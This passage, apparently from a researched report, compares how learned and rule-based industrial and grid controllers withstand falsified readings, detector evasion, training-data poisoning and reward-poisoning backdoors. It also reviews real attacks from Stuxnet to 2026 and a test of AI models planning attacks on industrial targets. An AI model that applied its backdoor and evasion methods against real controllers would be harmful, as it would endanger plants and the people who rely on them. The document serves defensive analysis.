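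By contrast, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes a SWaT detector that withstood most of the researchers' attempts to evade it. In one attack, a false high reading makes the plant drain a tank too far. When the detector used a single data field, the researchers found a version that escaped detection and would still drain the tank. With a second field, the version they found no longer had the intended physical effect. Evading a detector is easier than evading it while also doing damage, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show that an attacker can do both.

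*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on physical equipment. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an adversary in a simulated factory, then ran it on a liquid-mixing testbed with industrial controllers. The adversary delayed control messages to wear out valves and spoil the mixture, but did not change the sensor values. It earned more reward for disruption that five neural-network detectors did not flag. The table shows the share of attack activity the detectors caught. The last three rows are for the adversary's slow, cautious strategy.

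| Adversary | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% |
| Trained, no knowledge of the detectors | 69–70% |
| Trained, partial knowledge | 28–37% |
| Trained, full knowledge | 0.1% or less |

The second row makes the detectors look better than they were, because about half of their alarms in that test were false. The results suggest that secrecy about a detector helps protect it a great deal, though the uninformed adversary still degraded the detectors' performance. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test hand-built checks on the physical process, so their study does not show whether fixed rules would have done better.

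### Detecting replaced feedback without a model

An attacker can also cut the controller off from the plant and feed it false readings while steering the real plant away from its intended operation. An engineer with a model of the plant can compare the readings with the model's predictions. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no such model, but *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that what the controller has learned about rewards can be used to check the readings instead.

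Many RL algorithms learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After the action, the controller receives a reward r and a new state s′. Write V(s′) for its estimate of the best total reward from there, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The check calculates

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

at each step and averages it separately for every pair of state and action. If no estimate of Q is wrong by more than ε, honest feedback keeps each average within (1 + γ)ε of zero over a long run.

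The attacker invents readings from a model of the plant learned by watching it, and errors in that model shift the averages. Let Φ be the smallest shift they cause for any pair. The check is certain to catch the attack in the long run, with no false alarms, only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

Rani and Franceschetti call this an information advantage, because the controller must know the plant better than the attacker. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, Φ must exceed 0.28. If the attacker is active only part of the time, the shift shrinks in proportion, so when Φ is 1, the guarantee fails for attacks that run less than 28% of the time. The check may still catch such an attack, because one large average is enough for detection.

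An attacker with a perfect model of the system can invent readings that are statistically identical to real ones. Engineers can respond by adding a secret random signal to the commands and checking that the readings react to it.

Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the controller's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality, even one with a plant model, so lacking a model is not a fundamental handicap. However, the time their check requires also scales with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their experiment, and 3,610 for γ = 0.9. Controllers that must plan many steps ahead need a γ close to 1. The experiment had only 11 states, so it is weak evidence of how long a grid controller would need.

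An attacker may have more time than the controller to learn how the plant behaves. A controller whose weights are frozen after training stops improving its estimates, while an attacker can keep recording the plant for years. If the controller kept learning during operation, an attacker who falsified its readings could also change its future behaviour.

### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on power systems in *Data Poisoning* and found much less on poisoning than on falsified readings at run time. They attribute the gap to an assumption that training is secure.

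In one reviewed study, poisoned records misled electricity demand forecasts even with attack detectors in place. In another, several parties trained a shared forecasting model without exchanging their data, and compromised participants corrupted it by sending false updates. In a third, poisoning an RL agent that sets energy prices could stop it learning, lose it money or raise peak demand.

Detectors are vulnerable as well. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors by adding attack records to SWaT training data that was supposed to contain only normal operation. The added records made up 1% to 10% of the training data. The table gives F1 for six of the detectors.

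| Detector | Clean training data | Largest loss from poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares each reading with similar past ones) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Histogram of each sensor's values | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The detector that scored best on clean data lost half its score when the added records came to 1%. The simpler statistical methods started with lower scores, but those scores hardly changed. Adding random noise to the normal records did little harm to any of them.

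The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the most sensitive detectors. Ozbek and colleagues drew the poisoned records at random from the same attacks they used for testing, so some were probably recorded within moments of test records. A detector that compares new readings with similar past ones would then find a close match labelled normal. A real attacker would have to poison the archive before the attack, knowing less exactly what the attack data would look like. All 11 methods learn from data, so the experiment compares simple learning with complex learning and does not test hand-set limits.

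Poisoning can also plant a backdoor in a controller, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes a method that corrupts rewards during training and succeeds while altering less than 0.05% of the training data. Earlier methods relied on implausibly large rewards, but *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) achieves a similar effect with rewards kept within limits. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a real wheeled robot and notes that most earlier experiments used video games or simplified control tasks. These papers make a backdoor in a grid controller plausible but do not demonstrate one.

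The simulator is another possible target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, covers an attack that was tested on simulated navigation tasks and plants its trigger in the training environment. For energy systems, the risk is theoretical. Most of the learned controllers discussed here were trained entirely in simulation, so a false line impedance in the simulator could teach one of them a harmful response. The same false value would mislead a model predictive controller, but an engineer could find and correct it in the model file, whereas a learned controller would have to be retrained.

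### An inventory of entry points

| Entry point | Effect of learning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds | Experiments on detectors, demand forecasts and energy pricing; argument for grid controllers |
| Simulator | Adds, though an MPC's plant model is a similar target | Experiment on simulated navigation; argument for energy systems |
| Reward | Adds | Experiments in games and simplified tasks; argument for energy control |
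| Model updates | Adds if the model changes after installation | Experiment on a shared demand forecast; argument for controllers |
| Detector | Adds a boundary to probe and an alarm to trigger | Experiments on evasion; argument for triggering alarms deliberately |
| Published rules | May remove | Argument, with one experiment against it |
| Fixed thresholds | May remove | Simulated experiments on slow attacks |

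Model updates are hard to avoid entirely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, warns that models of a plant can drift out of date. Retraining corrects the drift but also gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the training data or the new model. Hand-built controllers need updates too, and an attacker who can install a new neural network on an inverter could probably rewrite its droop curve as well, so only the route through the training data is specific to learning.

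Replacing a published rule with a neural network may hide little from attackers, because Veith and colleagues' attacker did not need to know the rule and other attackers trained usable imitations of learned controllers. The change still means more work for the attacker, but it also makes the controller harder for the utility's own engineers to check.

Learned detectors also use thresholds, since each raises an alarm when its score crosses some cut-off, but the threshold applies to a different quantity. An attacker who knows H can calculate falsifications that leave the residual unchanged, but staying below a learned detector's cut-off requires knowing what normal operation looks like or having access to the detector.

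### Does the attack surface shift or grow?

One argument is that learning enlarges the attack surface. After an operator installs a learned controller or detector, an attacker can still falsify data from the sensors and communication links, and can also target the training data, the reward and the updates. On this view, learning can reduce the damage from an attack, but every learned component adds something else to protect.

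The argument that the attack surface moves is about which attacks remain usable. Suppose the operator keeps the residual check, adds a learned detector, and raises an alarm if either one triggers. Any falsification that now passes unnoticed would also have passed the residual check alone, so the detector can only reduce the attacker's options at run time. An attacker who used to need the grid model and access to ten meters may also have to imitate normal operation, and could find the training archive easier to attack. If the operator instead replaces the residual check, this reasoning no longer holds, and some crude falsifications the old check would have caught may get through.

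For detection, the shift argument is stronger as long as the older residual check stays in place. Even if an attacker poisons a learned detector so badly that it never raises an alarm, the operator still has the protection of the residual check, provided nobody has relaxed it.

The weak point is the response to an alarm. In the frequency controller of Fahim and colleagues, an alarm replaces the measured demand with a forecast. Agah and colleagues cite research in which weather data wrong by as little as one degree caused large errors in demand forecasts. An attacker who could both set off the alarm and falsify the weather data might therefore have a new way to control the frequency controller's input. Fahim and colleagues did not test this. An operator can avoid it by having a person confirm the alarm, but this slows the response.

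Controllers differ from detectors because only one controller commands the equipment at a time. Replacing a droop curve with a neural network changes the response to false readings, which may be better or worse, and adds the training process as a target. The attack surface therefore grows by an amount that depends on the design. A policy trained once in a well-protected simulator and then frozen adds relatively little. If the policy keeps learning from field data, an attacker who falsifies readings now can also influence its later behaviour. Limits on the controller's actions would still cap the damage in both cases, provided that whoever can update the network cannot also change the limits.

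## What attackers have done and what runs in practice

The laboratory studies assume that an attacker falsifies a controller's readings, and many also assume the attacker knows the plant in detail. In most documented attacks on infrastructure, attackers instead sent commands to equipment, rewrote controllers' programs or disabled devices. No public report describes falsified readings reaching a learned controller.

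| Attack | What the attackers did | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Sent harmful commands to centrifuges | Yes, to hide the damage |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Opened circuit breakers, then disabled equipment | None reported |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Opened circuit breakers with malware | None reported |
| Heating in Lviv, Ukraine, 2024 | Tampered with heating controllers | Yes, and the heating failed |
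| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Disabled equipment | None reported |
| Two Polish heat and power plants, 2025 | Stopped controllers at one, tried to wipe computers at the other | None reported |
| US industrial controllers, 2026 | Rewrote control programs | Yes, on operators' displays |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Changed passwords and network addresses | None reported |
| UK power plant, 2026 | Not public | Not public |

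### Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine

The Stuxnet malware damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version closed valves to raise the gas pressure, and another changed the centrifuges' speed. Both took over programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run a plant's control program. Ralph Langner, a security researcher who analysed the code, found that the valve version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The plant's own control program kept running on the replayed readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

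Stuxnet damaged the equipment with its own commands and used replayed readings to hide the damage. In the laboratory attacks, the controller itself does the harm by acting on false readings. Replacing the plant's control program with a neural network would not have stopped Stuxnet, because the malware had already cut that program off from the equipment.

In December 2015, attackers took remote control of operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also corrupted communication devices at substations, which slowed the recovery. A year later, malware known as Industroyer sent commands to the breakers at a substation near Kyiv, and this attack, like the first, did not require false sensor readings.

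The known case closest to the laboratory attacks occurred in January 2024, when attackers cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for nearly two days. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that they had made heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, so the system ran incorrectly. The attackers sent commands to the controllers and installed older firmware on them, rather than intercepting a sensor's signal. With that much access, they could probably have shut the heating off directly.

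### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, the attackers corrupted or deleted the software on remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a farm and the grid operator. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. Even if all the farms had stopped, the grid would have remained stable.

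A central controller that depended on those farms' readings would have received no data, so tests with missing sensors are a better guide to this attack than tests with falsified readings. Few comparisons include missing sensors. The traffic study by Li, Liu and colleagues does, and it found that the max-pressure rule did worse than either learned controller when half the sensors failed.

On the same day, attackers tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but its security software blocked the attempt. They got further at a smaller plant serving about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they entered from one of the wind farms through a private mobile network and spent a week exploring the plant's systems. Then they switched its PLCs to stop mode and locked them with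 a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks in Poland. CERT Polska attributed them to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says this second group was also behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), he calls the Polish operation the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy resources, meaning small generators such as wind and solar farms. If he is right about the group, it has attacked grids for a decade, mostly by operating or disabling equipment.

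### The United States and Britain, 2026

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes attacks on PLCs in water, energy and local government. The attackers copied the controllers' project files, which contain the control program, then altered or deleted parts of it. At one site they kept the logic that ran the process but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators.

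Attackers have also falsified the data on operators' screens. This matters for automatic control too, because an operator usually takes over when a controller misbehaves. An operator who relies on the same falsified data may make the same mistake as the controller.

In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices in the US and replaced their control programs with malicious ones. In both campaigns, the attackers changed what the controllers did with their readings, so robustness to false readings would not have helped.

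In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that they changed passwords and network addresses, and that their identity is uncertain. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. At about the same time, hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting Britain's wider power supply. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the type of plant and the devices involved are not public, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether false readings played a part.

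### Why falsified readings are rare

Falsifying readings is usually a harder way to cause damage than sending a command. An attacker who can stop a turbine's controller with one command doesn't need to work out which false reading would make the controller stop the turbine. Whether the controller is a neural network or a PID loop hardly matters against that attacker.

Falsified readings may also be underreported because they are easy to mistake for faults. Even at the smaller Polish plant, where the controllers had stopped altogether, the staff first blamed a contractor doing maintenance. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day, and the recovery had already erased the controllers' logs. A temperature sensor that read two degrees too high would have attracted much less attention. Lee says many organisations collect too little data from their industrial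 networks to establish what caused an incident.

Attackers' choice of method also depends on their aims. The attackers in Poland and the United States wanted disruption, which a sudden shutdown achieves. Someone who wanted to wear out a heat pump over several months, or raise a competitor's electricity bill, would have more reason to falsify readings and stay hidden.

Better basic security could make falsification more common. The attackers reached the Polish farms through internet-facing logins without two-factor authentication, and many devices inside still had default passwords. Once operators fix such weaknesses, some attackers may be able to reach only a sensor or its communication link.

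Attackers rarely used false readings in the recorded attacks, and learned controllers are still uncommon in the systems they attacked, so these attacks provide little evidence about how learned and rule-based controllers compare under false readings. For now, they give operators good reason to secure exposed devices before worrying about which kind of controller is more robust.

### Where learned controllers run

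The use of learned controllers for direct control is best documented in cooling. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was running the cooling at several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the most efficient actions that met its safety limits. A local control system checked each action before carrying it out, and operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

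In 2022, Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane described live experiments at two other facilities, where reinforcement learning cut cooling energy by about 9% and 13%. In 2024, Meta described a pilot in which a policy trained in simulation cut fan energy at its data centres by 20%. In January 2025, Trane bought BrainBox AI, whose commercial software adjusts the settings of buildings' existing heating and cooling controls.

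RL has also controlled industrial equipment directly. In 2022, an RL controller from the engineering company Yokogawa operated distillation valves at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year.

In most of these systems, the learned part works above or alongside conventional controls. Like the limits and backup rules discussed earlier, those controls protect against false readings only where they do not rely on the same sensors.

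Power grid operators mostly use machine learning for forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that give staff real-time information and recommendations. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, was still experimenting with AI in 2024. Its paper, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five things a company needs before it can successfully deploy and sustain AI. Traffic engineers also use AI for advice. Google's Green Light, for example, recommends changes to signal timing, and the city decides whether to make them.

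A system that only advises operators can still pass on the effects of false readings. If a forecast uses falsified demand data, an operator who follows it may send the same wrong command an automatic controller would have sent. But the operator has a chance to notice the problem if there is enough time and another source of information.

According to the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern PLCs use AI more directly, running small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state. Most of the guidance's other examples for industrial sites are early warnings, maintenance predictions and recommendations. Lee sees AI moving further into the control loop, with early adopters installing AI controllers and some companies exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He does not name any sites or say how much authority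 the systems have.

There is no comparable public record of an RL policy with permanent control of a grid's voltage or frequency, the task in most of the energy studies described earlier. Those policies have run almost entirely in simulation. Attackers have had few or no deployed policies to attack, so the absence of known attacks doesn't show that the policies are secure.

### AI and what attackers know

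Attackers in laboratory studies often know a great deal about the plant, as even the "weak" attacker in the microgrid study did. They know both how a type of equipment works in general and how a particular site is set up. AI models make the general knowledge much easier to acquire.

A security specialist told Sabin that attackers once needed to obtain an industrial device or study its manuals before targeting it. AI now reduces the time, cost and expertise required. On 19 August 2026, the NSA and four other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs. The agencies called this an active threat, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI said the activity had mainly involved reconnaissance and testing,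 with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The security company Frenos has also tested how well AI models can plan such attacks. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The strongest foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2%, and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Frenos used a fairly simple setup and expects better tools would have improved the results.

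The test measured planning and did not require the models to gather information about their targets. A model that can explain how a type of PLC works still lacks information about which sensor feeds which controller at a particular plant, or how strongly the controller responds. Attackers usually steal that information. Lee reports that several groups have taken configuration files and alarm data to learn how plants' control loops work, and that one spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure.

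The project files stolen in the US campaign are especially useful for this purpose because they can contain a hand-built controller's thresholds and gains, which would give an attacker the white-box access that many studies assume. An AI model could then help interpret the files and build a simulator for developing an attack. A stolen copy of a neural network's weights would give an attacker white-box access to a learned controller.

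The assumption that an attacker is well informed is therefore more realistic than it was a few years ago. But an attacker who can copy a controller's program can often rewrite it too, and then has little reason to falsify readings. Detailed knowledge is most useful to an attacker who has lost that access or who controls only some of the sensors. For example, an intruder might copy the files, lose access when the utility tightens its security, and return months later through a poorly protected meter.

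### Guidance and law

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies have published the most detailed official guidance on AI in industrial control, which is voluntary. They ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. They advise operators who do use AI to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

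Some of the advice would help against false readings. It includes checking an AI system's output against other sensors, including human senses, which could protect an operator whose screen shows false data. It also includes covering adversarial inputs and data poisoning in threat models. One example includes regular "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The section on testing recommends starting on test equipment and moving to more realistic systems, including real hardware connected to a simulation, before using the AI in production. It does not, however, recommend testing with falsified readings, so an operator could follow all of it using only accurate readings and never learn how the controller responds to false ones.

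NERC, the North American grid-reliability body, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper describes rapid growth in research and products as grids become more complex. NERC's white papers are not binding, so this one cannot require tests. CIP-012, one of NERC's mandatory standards, requires utilities to protect real-time data from tampering as it travels between control centres. It does not cover the link from a field sensor to its controller, or require tests of how a controller responds if the protection fails.

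US water utilities face even fewer requirements. Sabin notes that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic security, AI-based defences and the ability to keep services running during an attack.

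The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, and optimised false readings fit that description. The Act also requires testing, but it does not specify that tests must include falsified readings, how large the falsifications should be or how much damage is acceptable.

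These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is also unclear which controllers the rules will cover. The Act's definition of a safety component, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a voltage controller. But its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A controller that regulates a street's voltage every second may be too essential to fit that description. One that only reduces a building's energy bill may not have a safety function.

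The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules set by people, so the Act does not cover a droop curve or PID loop written entirely by engineers. A utility could therefore have to show that a learned controller withstands manipulated inputs, while the Act would not require this for the hand-built controller it replaces, even if both use the same sensor.
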